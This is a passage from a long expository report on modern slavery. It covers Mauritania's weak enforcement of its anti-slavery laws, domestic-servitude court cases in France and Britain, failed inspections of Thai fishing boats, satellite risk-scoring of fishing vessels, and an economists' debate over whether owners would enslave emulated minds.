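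Both accounts come from campaigners who took the victims' side, but they fit what UN investigators found. Shahinian saw court papers from several cases in which the victim had withdrawn. Victims and others told Obokata that the authorities often turned slavery complaints into charges of unpaid wages or employment of a minor. Local leaders also settle many cases informally, and Obokata points out that these mediators are usually closer to the masters than to the slaves. Cases that end as wage disputes do not appear in the statistics as slavery, so a government that looked only at its own records would find very little slavery.

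### From the Salem brothers to the special courts

Said and Yarg Salem were children when they escaped from slavery in April 2011. That November a court in Nouakchott convicted their master, Ahmed Ould El Hassine, of enslaving them and depriving them of schooling. It was the first conviction under the 2007 law. The court sentenced him to two years, less than half the legal minimum, and ordered him to pay about $4,700 in compensation. The prosecutor appealed the sentence as too lenient, and El Hassine appealed the verdict. After four months the Supreme Court released him on bail, and the case then stalled for years.

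SOS-Esclaves, Minority Rights Group International and the brothers' lawyer took the case to the African Union's committee of experts on the rights of children, which could find Mauritania at fault but had no power to arrest El Hassine. The committee ruled that Mauritania had failed the boys by not enforcing its own law and told the government to pay compensation and provide psychological support, according to ESCR-Net. Justice Info dates the ruling to late 2017, more than six years after the escape. The government gave the brothers identity papers, schooling and social care but ignored most of what the committee had recommended for other enslaved children, according to a joint report by SOS-Esclaves and its partners.

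The special court at Nema reached its first verdict on 16 May 2016, in the case of two women who had escaped with their children the year before from a family that had held the women since birth. Anti-Slavery International reported that one of them came under pressure to settle and withdraw, but that SOS-Esclaves' lawyer kept the case in court by using the new right of organisations to act. The judges convicted two men, aged 75 and 31, and sentenced each to five years with four suspended, although the 2015 law set a minimum of ten. On appeal in July, the women's compensation rose fourfold to over £12,000, but the prison terms stayed the same.

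In 2018 the court at Nouadhibou imposed much longer sentences. It gave 20 years each to a man and his son who had enslaved a family, and ten years to a woman who had enslaved three sisters, according to Justice Info's *Mauritania jails 3 for up to 20 years for slavery*. The woman had argued that she treated one of the sisters as her own child and so felt no need to pay her. The prosecutor answered that gentle slavery is still slavery. The father had died before the case ended, so his sentence could not be served.

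In May 2018 the council in charge of judges reassigned or removed the experienced presiding judges of the Nema and Nouakchott courts, according to the US State Department's *2019 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2019). Five years later the courts were still trying mostly slander cases, according to the department's *2023 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2023). They had no specialised prosecutors, and defendants frequently fled to neighbouring countries. Obokata writes that sentences under the 2015 law usually ranged from six months to two years until recently, which apparently leaves out the 2018 judgments. He adds that prisoners can shorten their terms, for instance through an appeal, a guarantor, or forgiveness from the victim, who may not be free to refuse it.

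### Judgments that nobody carried out

In *Slavery Victims Struggle for Justice in Mauritania*, an investigation for the Arab journalism network ARIJ, Salem (2022) followed people who had won in court but gained almost nothing from it.

A woman called Mabrouka escaped in 2015 after 25 years of unpaid housework near Bassikounou, on the eastern border. Her master, who had inherited her when she was a small child, confessed. She waited five years for a hearing, which he did not attend. The judge sentenced him to 15 years, awarded her about $14,000 and ordered the authorities to enter her in the civil register at once. Nobody enforced the ruling. SOS-Esclaves told a journalist that the man had influence in the area and that judges there sometimes belonged to the same tribes as defendants.

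Maymouna was seven when she fled in 2011. She travelled 280 kilometres before she met activists who helped her file a complaint. In 2019 a court sentenced both her masters to prison and ordered the rest of her family freed. By 2022 neither man had gone to prison and she had received no compensation. She had also been unable to finish school because she still had no identity card.

Salem writes that dozens of people are in this position, but he documents only these two cases in detail. The Ministry of Justice did not answer his questions. The UN's findings support his account. In one case, judges in Nema sentenced two defendants to 20 years each, the legal maximum, but neither was in court and it was unclear who would look for them. Obokata calls this de facto impunity.

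The statistics do not distinguish long sentences passed in the defendant's absence from those that are served. But in at least one recent case, a court sentenced a defendant who was present to ten years under a 2020 trafficking law, and the victim received compensation from a new public fund.

### How many cases, year by year

No one publishes a continuous series of slavery cases, so the figures below come from several bodies that counted different things.

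| Period | Complaints and prosecutions | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 to late 2009 | No prosecutions | None |
| 2011 | Salem brothers' case tried | 1, with a two-year sentence |
| 2012 to early 2015 | Complaints stalled or withdrawn | None |
| 2016 | Eight more cases waiting at Nema | 2, with one year each to serve |
| 2018 | Courts had received 47 cases with 53 suspects | 3, one of them of a dead man |
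| 2020 | Four people tried at Nouadhibou | 3, two of them in absentia |
| May 2022 | 38 cases before the courts, 31 of them on appeal | Not stated |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | 46 cases pending | 51 judgments in slavery and trafficking cases, outcomes not stated |
| 2023–24 | 9 people prosecuted for hereditary slavery | 5 |
| 2024–25 | None reported for hereditary slavery | None reported |

Adding the people in the ARIJ investigation and the two absent men at Nema brings the number of identifiable convictions since 2007 to about twenty. A few may be duplicates, and the 51 judgments of 2022 and 2023 may include others. Still, Mauritania seems to have convicted one or two people of slavery in an average year, and some of them never went to prison.

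Of the 38 cases in May 2022, only seven were at first instance. The others were waiting in the appeal courts or the Supreme Court, where the Salem brothers' case had also stalled. Court officials told Obokata that a slavery case took at least one or two years. He met several people whose cases had been open for at least five years, including some who had complained in 2013.

In October 2024 Mauritania passed a law replacing the three regional courts with a single one for slavery, trafficking and migrant smuggling, and moving all pending cases there, according to the US Department of Labor's *Child Labor and Forced Labor Reports*. The new court opened in February 2025, and hearings stopped for six months during the change. The government lists the law among its main reforms in its latest report to the UN Human Rights Council. The US State Department credited Mauritania that year with stronger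 enforcement against trafficking because prosecutions had risen from 10 to 15, although those for hereditary slavery had fallen from nine to none.

The new court has its own prosecutor and investigating judge, which the old courts lacked, but it may be harder to reach. The Nema court had begun holding hearings in outlying places after the government doubled the special courts' budgets in 2023. If the new court sits only in Nouakchott, a witness from Bassikounou will have to travel about 1,500 kilometres. The government provides no transport for victims and does not allow them to testify by video.

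### Four estimates that do not make a trend

The Global Slavery Index put the number of people in modern slavery in Mauritania at 155,600 in 2014, at 90,000 in 2018 and at 149,000 in 2023. Amnesty International cited an estimate of 43,000 for 2016.

The swings in these figures more likely come from changes in the index's methods between editions, as happened with the world total, than from real changes in slavery. If the figures showed a real trend, more than 110,000 people would have left slavery between 2014 and 2016, while the courts convicted two slaveholders. The number enslaved would then have doubled within two years and risen by another two-thirds by 2023. No event in Mauritania explains changes that large. The index also covers every kind of modern slavery, not just the descent-based kind.

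There is also no national count to check the estimates against. The government does not record slaves in its census or collect data on ethnicity. IRA has given a much higher estimate of up to 500,000, but this includes Haratine who live under some form of control by their former masters. Nobody knows the true total, which could well be in the hundreds of thousands if it includes everyone who depends on a former master for land, but may be far smaller if it includes only people whom a master could give away.

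The authorities find very few of the victims, whichever estimate is used. In 2024–25 they identified 30 people in hereditary slavery, the first in several years. That is about one in every 5,000 people in the 2023 estimate, or one in every 1,400 in the estimate of 43,000. Two hotlines take reports of trafficking, and one handled more than 300 calls that year, but the government did not report finding any victims through either.

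### The official view

For many years the official view was that slavery had ended and only its after-effects remained. In 2001 a government representative told a UN committee that Mauritanian society "had never known servitude". Most officials who met Shahinian in 2009 accepted that slavery still existed in remote areas, but others said it could not exist because the law had abolished it. They blamed poverty for what they called its "vestiges".

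Mauritania's own courts have convicted people of holding slaves, and in 2024–25 its officials identified 30 victims. These findings are hard to reconcile with the official view that only the after-effects of slavery are left. That view is partly right, since most Haratine have no master and poverty does keep many people close to the families that once owned theirs. ENACT's *Africa Organised Crime Index 2025* (2025) finds that hereditary slavery persists, with signs of a shift towards other kinds of exploitation.

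The official view also influences what the government pays for. In 2009 it set up a programme against the "remnants" of slavery, which covered 397 villages and offered schooling, health care and help earning a living. Shahinian gives its budget as about $3,440, or less than nine dollars a village, which is so low that it may be a mistake. The programme was meant to relieve poverty, and it did nothing for people who still had a master. The current anti-poverty agency, Taazour, has no mandate on slavery. Its managers told Obokata that aid for particular groups would be divisive.

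President Mohamed Ould Ghazouani has since said that denying slavery is the wrong approach, and in 2024 the government more than doubled the fund for trafficking victims, to about $456,000. Sahara Medias reported that on 23 August 2026 the official human rights commission called for further action against slavery and its effects, and said that legislation alone would not end it. Some local officials still deny that hereditary slavery exists, and some senior officials accuse activists of inventing cases.

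### The people who report slavery

The most persistent activists belong to IRA, and several of its leaders have been imprisoned. In the first Nema verdict, in 2016, two slaveholders received 12 months to serve. The next day, the Supreme Court freed IRA's president, Biram Dah Abeid, and a colleague, who had been in jail for more than 20 months over a peaceful protest against slavery.

In April 2026 police arrested two members of parliament who belong to IRA, Mariem Cheikh and Ghamou Achour. According to AP (2026), they had called for the president's removal on social media and accused the justice system of treating Black citizens and the descendants of slaves as second-class. Africanews' *Two Mauritania MPs jailed for accusing president of racial discrimination* (2026) reports that they had also called the president a mentor of "apartheid in Mauritania". On 4 May a court in Nouakchott sentenced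 each to four years in prison, confiscated their phones and closed their online accounts.

The Media Foundation for West Africa described the trial in allAfrica's *Mauritania* (2026). The law entitles defence lawyers to at least three days' notice of such a hearing, but the court telephoned them the night before. The lawyers walked out in protest, and the judges reached a verdict without them in under two hours. By July the president had pardoned both women, Africanews reported.

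The charges against the MPs concerned what they had written about the president and the state, and did not involve any particular master or slave. Their case therefore shows the risk of criticising the government over slavery and race more than the risk of reporting a slaveholder.

A second trial that summer had a closer link to slavery. It grew out of a suspected slavery case that IRA had reported to the authorities in February 2026. On 13 August a criminal court in Nouakchott sentenced three IRA officials, including its general coordinator and its head of human rights, to four years in prison and released three other defendants, according to الأخبار's *إدانة ثلاثة من مسؤولي "إيرا" الحقوقية بالسجن 4 سنوات* (2026). Abeid condemned the speed of the trial and the harshness of the sentences, and said the authorities were leaving corruption cases alone, الأخبار reported the next day.

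The activists' sentences do not show whether the person IRA reported was a slave. Activists can be wrong about a case, and a court can punish them even when they are right. The number of activists in prison also does not show how many slaves there are, since a government might silence its critics whether slavery was common or rare.

The trials may discourage people from reporting slavery. Many slaves cannot complain for themselves, so most cases depend on an outsider who is willing to speak up. The three IRA officials were sentenced to four times as long in prison as the slaveholders at Nema had to serve, so someone in a distant village who suspects a neighbour of keeping a slave may reasonably say nothing. If complaints fall after August 2026, the reason may be fear rather than a drop in the number of slaves.

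## Private homes and fishing vessels, where inspectors seldom go

Mauritanians who escape from slavery often find that the police and judges side with the master. A domestic worker in Paris or London can expect a fairer hearing, but she usually has to get out of the house first. Inspectors sometimes board fishing boats, count the crew and leave without noticing that some of the men are in forced labour.

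### Entering a private home

Under the ILO's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, an inspector with proper credentials can enter a factory at any hour without notice. Homes are harder to enter because human rights treaties and many constitutions protect them from official intrusion. The ILO's 1969 convention on farm inspections contains the usual compromise, which lets an inspector enter the fields and barns, but not the farmer's house unless he consents or the authorities give special permission.

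A domestic worker's whole workplace is a private house, and her employer is usually the person who can refuse an inspector entry. A family that has taken its cleaner's passport has much more reason to refuse than one that treats her well, so inspections that require consent mostly reach the homes where they are least needed.

Article 17 of the ILO's *Domestic Workers Convention, 2011 (No. 189)* requires states to set up complaint mechanisms that domestic workers can use, and to develop inspection, enforcement and penalties that take account of the special character of domestic work. These measures must specify when an official may enter a household, "having due respect for privacy", but only as far as national law permits. A state can therefore comply without ever letting inspectors enter a home against the owner's wishes. Article 16, on access to courts, may matter more in practice because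 it lets a representative act for a worker who cannot go to court herself.

The ILO also adopted a recommendation, printed with the treaty in *Decent Work for Domestic Workers* (2011). It suggests hotlines with interpreters, emergency housing, and visits to a household before a migrant worker moves in. Visits are easier to arrange at that stage because the employer still wants something from the authorities, but they cannot show how he will treat her a year later.

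In some countries, labour inspectors may need a court's approval to enter a private home. South Africa's Basic Conditions of Employment Act lets an inspector enter with the consent of the owner or occupier, or with authorisation from the Labour Court. To get that authorisation, she must persuade the court under oath that she needs to enter. Uruguay's 2006 law on domestic work lets inspectors visit a home if they presume a breach of labour law and a judge has issued an order. They must report back to the judge within 48 hours.

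Requiring a court order to inspect a home is sensible, since few people would want officials free to walk into their kitchens. But an inspector needs grounds for suspicion to get the order, and in a closed household those grounds nearly always have to come from someone who has been inside. If the worker has no phone and the family has no visitors, the inspector has no evidence to show a judge. A law that protected private computers as strictly as homes would create the same difficulty for inspectors looking for emulated minds.

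### A housemaid in Paris

Siwa-Akofa Siliadin came to Paris from Togo in 1994, aged 15, with a woman named in court papers as Mrs D. According to HHR Guide's *European Court of Human Rights protecting a migrant child from forced labor*, Mrs D. had promised to arrange her immigration papers, find her a school and let her work off her airfare. Instead, Siliadin became an unpaid housemaid and her passport was confiscated. Later that year Mrs D. "lent" her to a couple, Mr and Mrs B., who kept her. According to the Council of Europe's *Prohibition of slavery and forced labour*, she worked 15 hours a day for several years without pay or leave.

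The couple could keep her without locking her in because her tourist visa had expired and they exploited her fear that the police would arrest her, according to Quimbee's *Siliadin v. France*. Outsiders saw her regularly, since she took the children to their activities and sometimes went to Mass, but a young woman looking after children does not arouse suspicion in Paris.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Siliadin v. France* (2005) describes how she got out on her second attempt. She first left in late 1995 with help from a Haitian acquaintance, who housed her and paid her to look after two children. After some months an uncle told her to go back because the couple had promised to put her papers in order, but they did not. She eventually recovered her passport and confided in a neighbour, who alerted a French charity, the Committee against Modern Slavery. The charity went to the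 prosecutor, and in July 1998 the police came to the flat. Until she spoke to the neighbour, no official had a reason to look, so no court order or inspection power would have helped her.

After the police found her, a Paris court convicted the couple in 1999, but an appeal court acquitted them the following year. France had no crime of servitude at the time. The two articles of the criminal code at issue, which CRIN's *Siliadin v. France* lists as 225-13 and 225-14, covered exploitation through labour and degrading working and living conditions. Both required that the employer had abused the victim's vulnerability or dependence. The appeal judges were not convinced of this, partly because she spoke French, could move about and had contact with her family. The prosecution did not challenge the acquittal, which left only her claim for compensation.

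Siliadin then took her case against France to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for her in July 2005. The judges found that the couple had held her in servitude and exacted forced labour from her, but had not enslaved her, because they had not exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her. This is a narrow reading of the 1926 definition, which is not limited to legal status. More important for later cases, the court held that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to criminalise such treatment by private persons and to prosecute it effectively, as the case note *Siliadin v France* records. French law at the time did not meet that standard.

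Reform took several more years. France had widened the two offences and raised the penalties in 2003, while the case was pending. In December 2011 the committee of governments that supervises the court's judgments adopted *Case of Siliadin against France*, its resolution on France's response. The following year the court found France in breach again, over a girl from Burundi whose relatives had made her do their housework. Parliament made forced labour and servitude separate crimes in 2013, nineteen years after Siliadin arrived in Paris. Servitude now carries up to ten years in prison.

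### A diplomat's household in Britain

A diplomat's home has much stronger protection than an ordinary one. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, officials may not enter it without consent, even with a warrant. A diplomat is also immune from criminal prosecution in the host country unless his own government waives the immunity. He is generally immune from civil claims too, but there is an exception for "any professional or commercial activity" outside his official functions, which was the central issue in the UK Supreme Court case *Basfar v Wong* (2022).

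Josephine Wong, from the Philippines, worked for a Saudi diplomat called Basfar, who brought her to Britain in 2016. He asked an employment tribunal to dismiss her claim for wages, arguing that he had diplomatic immunity. The courts had to rule on immunity before hearing any evidence, so for that ruling they assumed her account was true. She said she could leave the house only to put out the rubbish and could speak to her family only twice a year. By her account, she worked from early morning until late at night and had to wear a doorbell so that Basfar's family could summon her at any time. They paid her a fraction of her wages at first and later nothing. She escaped in May 2018, after almost two years.

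An earlier case, *Reyes v Al-Malki*, had left the law unclear. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Supreme Court explores the limits of diplomatic immunity* recounts how another domestic worker sued a diplomat over underpayment and harassment. The Supreme Court let her claim go ahead in 2017 because he had since left his post and his remaining immunity covered only official acts. Lord Sumption added that exploiting a domestic worker was not a commercial activity, but other judges doubted this. The tribunal in Wong's case declined to follow Lord Sumption's view, but an appeal tribunal followed it, and the case then went straight to the Supreme Court.

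In July 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for Wong by three votes to two. CMS's *No diplomatic immunity for perpetrators of modern slavery* explains that all five judges agreed that ordinary employment of a domestic worker is not a commercial activity. The majority held that exploiting a domestic worker for profit is a commercial activity. On the assumed facts, Basfar had gained a substantial sum by taking Wong's labour for almost nothing, and the court called his control over her "extensive and despotic". The majority used existing international law on servitude, forced labour and trafficking to distinguish exploitation from ordinary employment, and Wong's treatment, if proved, fell under all three.

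The minority could not see how failing to pay a servant turns housework into commerce, an objection Dyke and McGlaughlin set out in their article on the case. The objection has some force, because a family that eats the meals its maid cooks is not selling anything, and a diplomat who underpays her saves money whether or not he lets her leave the house on Sundays. The majority answered that the immunity exists to protect the ordinary contracts of a diplomat's daily life, and that such exploitation lies far outside them. This distinction is workable, but a harsh employer who stops short of forced labour keeps his immunity.

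Ryan describes the ruling as the first by a senior court anywhere to read the exception this way. Wong's allegations still had to go to a hearing unless Basfar admitted them, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2022). The ruling applies only to civil claims, as Wiss-Carline (2026) makes clear. Police still cannot enter a diplomat's home to look for a captive maid, and prosecutors cannot charge him if she gets out. The right to sue is therefore most useful to a woman who has already escaped, though the risk of a large claim for back pay might deter some employers.

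### Thailand's port inspections

Thailand went much further than France or Britain in sending officials to the workplace. In June 2014 the *Guardian* reported that trafficked men on Thai boats were catching fish that ended up as feed for exported shrimp. Ten days later the United States moved Thailand to the lowest tier of its trafficking ranking. In April 2015 the European Commission threatened trade sanctions over illegal fishing, and within eight days the military government set up inspection centres along the whole coast.

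Human Rights Watch's *Hidden Chains* (2018) describes the system, called Port-in, Port-out. Officials from several agencies were supposed to check each commercial boat whenever it left or returned. Two of the 14 items on their list concerned the crew: the men's employment contracts and their registration as migrants. Teams at sea were also meant to inspect a tenth of each province's vessels.

A government report counted 474,334 fishery workers inspected and not one case of forced labour. (Human Rights Watch dates the report to 2015 in one place and 2016 in another.) The number very likely includes the same men many times, since a boat that made ten trips passed through port twenty times. Even so, the result says a lot about the inspections. When a search misses all n people it ought to find, statisticians can put a rough ceiling on its chance of finding any one of them:

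detection rate < 3 / n (with 95% confidence).

If 1% of the men inspected were in forced labour, then n is about 4,740, and the chance that a check would expose any one of them was below 0.07%. This ceiling is approximate because the formula assumes that the checks were independent, and the same men may have been checked repeatedly. The 1% figure is probably too low, since a 2012 survey of 496 fishers found almost one in five working against their will under threat of a penalty.

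Human Rights Watch interviewed 248 current and former fishers between 2015 and 2017, including 95 whom the authorities or others had already recognised as trafficking victims. It judged that 90 of 138 fishers still working on boats were in forced labour. It did not choose these men at random and warns that the proportion does not apply to the whole industry. A vice-admiral at the command centre for illegal fishing called the research one-sided and "somewhat obsolete", according to BenarNews' *Deplorable Conditions Persist in Thai Fishing Industry*. Even if the selection was one-sided, it is hard to reconcile several dozen men in forced labour with an official count of zero.

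### Why the inspectors missed it

The main reason is that the port teams hardly spoke to the crews. A Cambodian fisher in Rayong said officials lined the men up, looked at their cards, called their names and left once they had raised their hands. Human Rights Watch saw one inspection completed without the boat or the full crew present. At another, the official had just finished when he noticed the researcher, so he told the confused skipper that the inspection was not over and took the papers back.

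Pink identity cards also misled the inspectors. Thailand introduced the cards in 2014 to register undocumented migrants, and officials in nine provinces said that anyone who held one could not be a victim of trafficking. Yet every working fisher whom Human Rights Watch found in forced labour in 2016 had one. The cards helped stop fishers from leaving, because they tied each man to his employer, whose written permission he needed to change jobs. Skippers also often kept the cards.

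Employment contracts were equally poor evidence. None of the 248 men had a copy of his contract, and only one remembered reading it. Most assumed they had signed it among the papers a broker put in front of them.

Even inspectors who looked for abuse often looked for the wrong signs. In 2014 a police general told the BBC that a boat had no forced labour because it had no detention room and the men's faces and eyes showed no sign of it. Another official said, "We ask them to smile—and mostly people smile." But Human Rights Watch found 20 situations of forced labour among working crews, and in 19 of them the men had taken the job willingly. They could not leave because the employer held months of their wages, claimed they owed him money or refused to let them transfer. Thai law at the time punished trafficking but had no separate offence of forced labour, so an inspector who recognised such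 a case might not have known what to charge.

Some inspections did include real questions, but the men had good reasons not to answer them truthfully. Boatswains, who supervise the deck crew, had coached fishers in Chumphon on what to say. Many port teams had no interpreter until 2017, and some used a boatswain or a pier manager instead. On one boat in Rayong, inspectors brought interpreters and questioned the crew for about half an hour, within earshot of the skipper. A man who complained might go back to sea with him the same evening, and in several ports the brokers paid the local police. (An emulation's owner, who controls its signals, could even alter its answers.)

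In October 2015 officials stopped a trawler called *Wannit Pramong* in the Malacca Strait and took its six Burmese fishers aboard a police vessel. Interpreters asked each whether he wanted to leave, and five said yes. The police then sent the men back to the trawler without an escort to fetch their belongings. The skipper followed them to the cabin and warned that their rescuers would sell them to another port. When he lined them up on deck to shout their decision across the water, only four said they still wanted to go. The police accepted the other two men's answer and left them on the boat.

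The skipper's threat was believable because an earlier rescue had gone wrong. A few months earlier, police had taken five men off two other boats in the same fleet and questioned them in front of the company's owner. According to survivors, local officers bullied the men into lying, and the employer later paid each man about $150. Afterwards, a broker's husband told one crew to go ahead and call the charities because he did not care.

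A poor interview can also weaken a later prosecution. Sopheak Phon, a Cambodian, said that his employer had locked him and 28 others in a company compound at night before sending them to the Indian Ocean. Police caught him when he tried to escape and drove him back to the employer. In early 2017 a court in Ranong threw out two trafficking cases involving him and his companions. One of its reasons was that officials had already asked the men whether they consented to work on the boats.

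Fishers told Human Rights Watch that, because of the port checks, skippers now had to account to the navy for anyone who failed to come back, which made it harder for a man to disappear at sea. But the count was fairly easy to evade. In December 2016 a patrol stopped a trawler with ten Cambodians on board who had not been there when it left port.

Thailand has since changed some of the laws that Human Rights Watch criticised. It ratified the 2014 Protocol on forced labour in 2018. In 2019 it made forced labour a separate offence and became the first country in Asia to ratify the ILO's Work in Fishing Convention. An inspector who hears that a skipper is withholding a man's wages now has a clearer charge to bring, but the man still has to be able to tell her out of the skipper's hearing.

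### Watching the ships from orbit

Boats that rarely come into port mostly escape even weak inspections. Some stay at sea for months or years by transferring their catch to cargo ships that bring them food and fuel. Oceana's *Never Ending Voyages* (2024) points out that this leaves authorities few chances to inspect them. On the high seas, a ship is mainly subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies. A foreign warship may board it on reasonable suspicion of slave trading, but withheld wages would probably not justify boarding.

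Many ships can be tracked, however, because they carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS). It broadcasts their position to prevent collisions, and satellites pick up the signals. In *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor in the world's fishing fleet*, McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021) tested whether these tracks could show which boats were likely to use forced labour. They used data from Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that maps fishing from such signals.

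The researchers collected 193 reported cases of forced labour on named vessels from journalists, charities and official investigations. Only 58 of those vessels had transmitted enough positions to follow. After matching names and dates and keeping the three kinds of boat with usable cases, the researchers had 21 or 22 examples to learn from (their paper gives both numbers). Most reports did not say when the abuse took place, so they assumed it happened in the year before the report appeared.

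They then described each boat in each year using 27 features. Some were behaviours that charities and reporters had linked to forced labour, such as long voyages, gaps of more than 24 hours in the signal, and meetings at sea with other ships. Others described the boat itself, including its engine power, crew size and whether it sailed under a flag of convenience (registration in a country with light regulation).

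A program that learns to identify boats using forced labour normally needs examples of boats with and without it. McDonald and colleagues could find no list of boats known to be free of forced labour. Apart from the known cases, they had about 66,000 boat-years, any of which might include unreported abuse. They therefore used a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Their program repeatedly drew a small random sample of the unknown boats and learned to tell them from the known cases. An undetected case among the unknown boats affected only some of the samples, so combining many rounds reduced its influence on the results. The researchers then set a threshold above which they classed a boat as "high-risk".

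Boats with reported forced labour behaved differently from other boats. Those that were trawlers or longliners, which trail lines with thousands of hooks, went further from port, made fewer and longer voyages, and fished more hours a day. The program assessed 16,261 boats between 2012 and 2018 and classed 2,300 to 4,200 of them (14% to 26%) as high-risk in at least one year. An estimated 57,000 to 100,000 people worked on these high-risk boats, but nobody knows how many of them were in forced labour.

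The program relied most on engine power, distance from port, the number of voyages and daily fishing hours. Except for engine power, these follow fairly directly from how forced labour works at sea. A skipper who avoids ports gives his crew fewer chances to run away and officials fewer chances to meet them, but his absence from port is visible from space. Inspectors have no such advantage with a house, which shows little from outside. The signs are still indirect, much as a computer's power use might suggest its size without revealing what it was running.

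### A risk score is not proof

In *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a 'proof of concept'*, Swartz, Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues (2021) objected to the program's data, assumptions and testing, and warned that its results could misinform policy. Their criticism of the data is hard to dismiss because there were so few known cases. The program recognised an average of 92% of the known offenders that the researchers withheld for testing, but with 22 boats, each success or failure moves that figure by about 4.5 percentage points. Somebody had also already reported these boats, so the test could not measure how well the program finds abuse of a kind that goes unreported.

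The program classed between 45% and 94% of squid-fishing boats as high-risk, compared with 1% to 4% of trawlers. Squid boats may really be that much worse, or the program may have partly learned to recognise the fleets that journalists had investigated, a bias that McDonald and colleagues acknowledge. The Thai crews in *Hidden Chains* worked mainly on trawlers, which the program rarely flagged, and on purse seiners, which encircle fish with a net and which it did not assess.

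In their *Reply to Swartz et al.* (2021), McDonald and colleagues defended their testing method as suitable for small samples, but agreed that biased data could lead to unjustified action with serious consequences for people. They also made clear that "high-risk" is not a probability. A boat above the threshold resembles the known cases more than most boats do, but its score cannot be read as, say, a 70% chance of using forced labour.

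*In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, an interview with a Global Fishing Watch data scientist, describes a newer test of the model. The organisation obtained a confidential list of vessels certified under the Work in Fishing Convention, which sets standards for crews' working conditions. The latest version of the model cleared more than 90% of the certified vessels and flagged more than 90% of the vessels with reported forced labour.

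Those are good results, but even 90% accuracy on both sides can produce many false alarms. If s is the share of all boats that use forced labour, the share of flagged boats that really do so is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)).

If 50 of 1,000 boats use forced labour, the program flags 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flagged boats use forced labour. If 200 boats use it, the share rises to about 69%. The true error rate may be higher, since owners who seek certification probably run their boats differently from ordinary owners who also treat their crews well.

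A score like this can still save inspectors a lot of time. In the first example, they would find an offender on one in three boats from the flagged list, compared with one in twenty chosen at random. A court could not convict a skipper on those odds, but they justify inspecting his boat at the pier. Joo says a flag should lead to an inspection and a check of contracts and crew shifts, because a boat that fishes around the clock may simply carry two crews.

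Selig, Nakayama and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, combined experts' ratings of risk with vessel tracking instead of training a program on known offenders. Their method does not depend on a couple of dozen cases, but it relies on what the experts already believe.

Both methods work only on ships that broadcast their positions. Skippers can deliberately switch off their transmitters, and *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022) estimated that this hides up to 6% of fishing vessels' activity. The gaps can arouse suspicion, but a boat that has never carried a transmitter leaves none. In the 193 reported cases, 70% of the vessels either had no transmitter or sent too few signals to follow.

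Finding someone to act on the warning is harder. Boats that the program flagged as high-risk visited ports in 79 countries in 2018, and 39 of those countries had joined a treaty against illegal fishing that allows for port inspections. But Joo says there are almost no labour inspections in the fishing industry, and that port inspectors often lack the training for them. A conviction and a penalty were recorded in only four of the 193 reported cases. Of 23 vessels with reported forced labour that the researchers followed, 13 were still operating in 2018, though some may have changed owners. The program classed 11 of those 13 as high-risk.

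## The Hanson and Caplan dispute over whether owners would gain by enslaving emulations

A skipper who withholds his crew's wages has an obvious reason to keep inspectors away. Someone who hid an emulated mind would have to pay for its hardware and risk prison, so he would need a reason too. In 2016 the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, who were colleagues, argued on their blogs about whether enslaving emulations would be profitable. They were forecasting a future economy and did not discuss how to enforce a ban, but their arguments help show who would be tempted to break one.

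The dispute began with Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he imagines an economy that runs on emulations, or "ems", in competitive markets with little regulation. An employer can train one emulation for a job and copy it as often as he likes, so Hanson expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. He allows that some emulations might be slaves, but writes that low wages "remove most profits from slave ownership".

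### Caplan's case for slavery

Caplan disagreed in a review that June, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He asked why owners would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who never complain, and drive them with threats of pain. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so this future does not trouble him. But his forecast is based on what owners would gain, so it could still hold if emulations were conscious.

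In July Caplan argued that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, and that the law would reflect this. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could copy docile people and enslave them. In his view, the only selfish reason to treat a worker better than a slave is that the boss does not know how much she can do. An owner of emulations could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and noting what they achieved. He could then threaten all later copies with horrible pain if they did less. Caplan saw little reason why owners would ever give up this control.

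Testing copies would solve an old problem for slaveholders that Caplan had described on the website Econlib in June. Masters could not easily tell laziness from lack of ability, and one who threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of his slaves. Masters therefore often added rewards such as cash or better treatment. Copies of one person would have nearly the same abilities, so an owner could set a quota that all of them could just about reach.

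Caplan has less evidence for his claim about sympathy. In another Econlib post, he predicted that people would treat emulations worse than animals and "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people stop caring about someone once they learn he is a machine. A reader replied that television episodes are extremely weak evidence, and recalled a short story in which a character feels terrible guilt for hurting a robot that shrieks.

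Caplan assumes that the law would ignore emulations. Even if a law freed them instead, its enforcement would depend partly on public sympathy. Police and jurors who thought of an emulation as a game character would be slow to investigate or convict its owner, much as Mauritanian officials have been slow to act against slaveholders.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He assumes they would be high earners at the peak of their careers, who would hardly volunteer for slavery. This is a good reason to think the first emulations would start out free, but a weaker reason to think later copies would, since a volunteer who has died cannot supervise what happens to the scan, and her emulation may not know about every copy.

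### Coercion and complex work

Hanson's main objection is that fear is a poor way to get good work from people whose jobs require judgement. In *Oarsman Pay Parable* he explains this with a galley. If the boss can see each oarsman, he can whip whoever slacks. If he sees only the speed of the ship, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrived, the weather may have mattered more than the rowing, and an oarsman gains little by pulling harder. Suppose that hard work raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 51%. A slave who does his best will still be punished 49 times in 100 instead of 50, so he has little reason to try.

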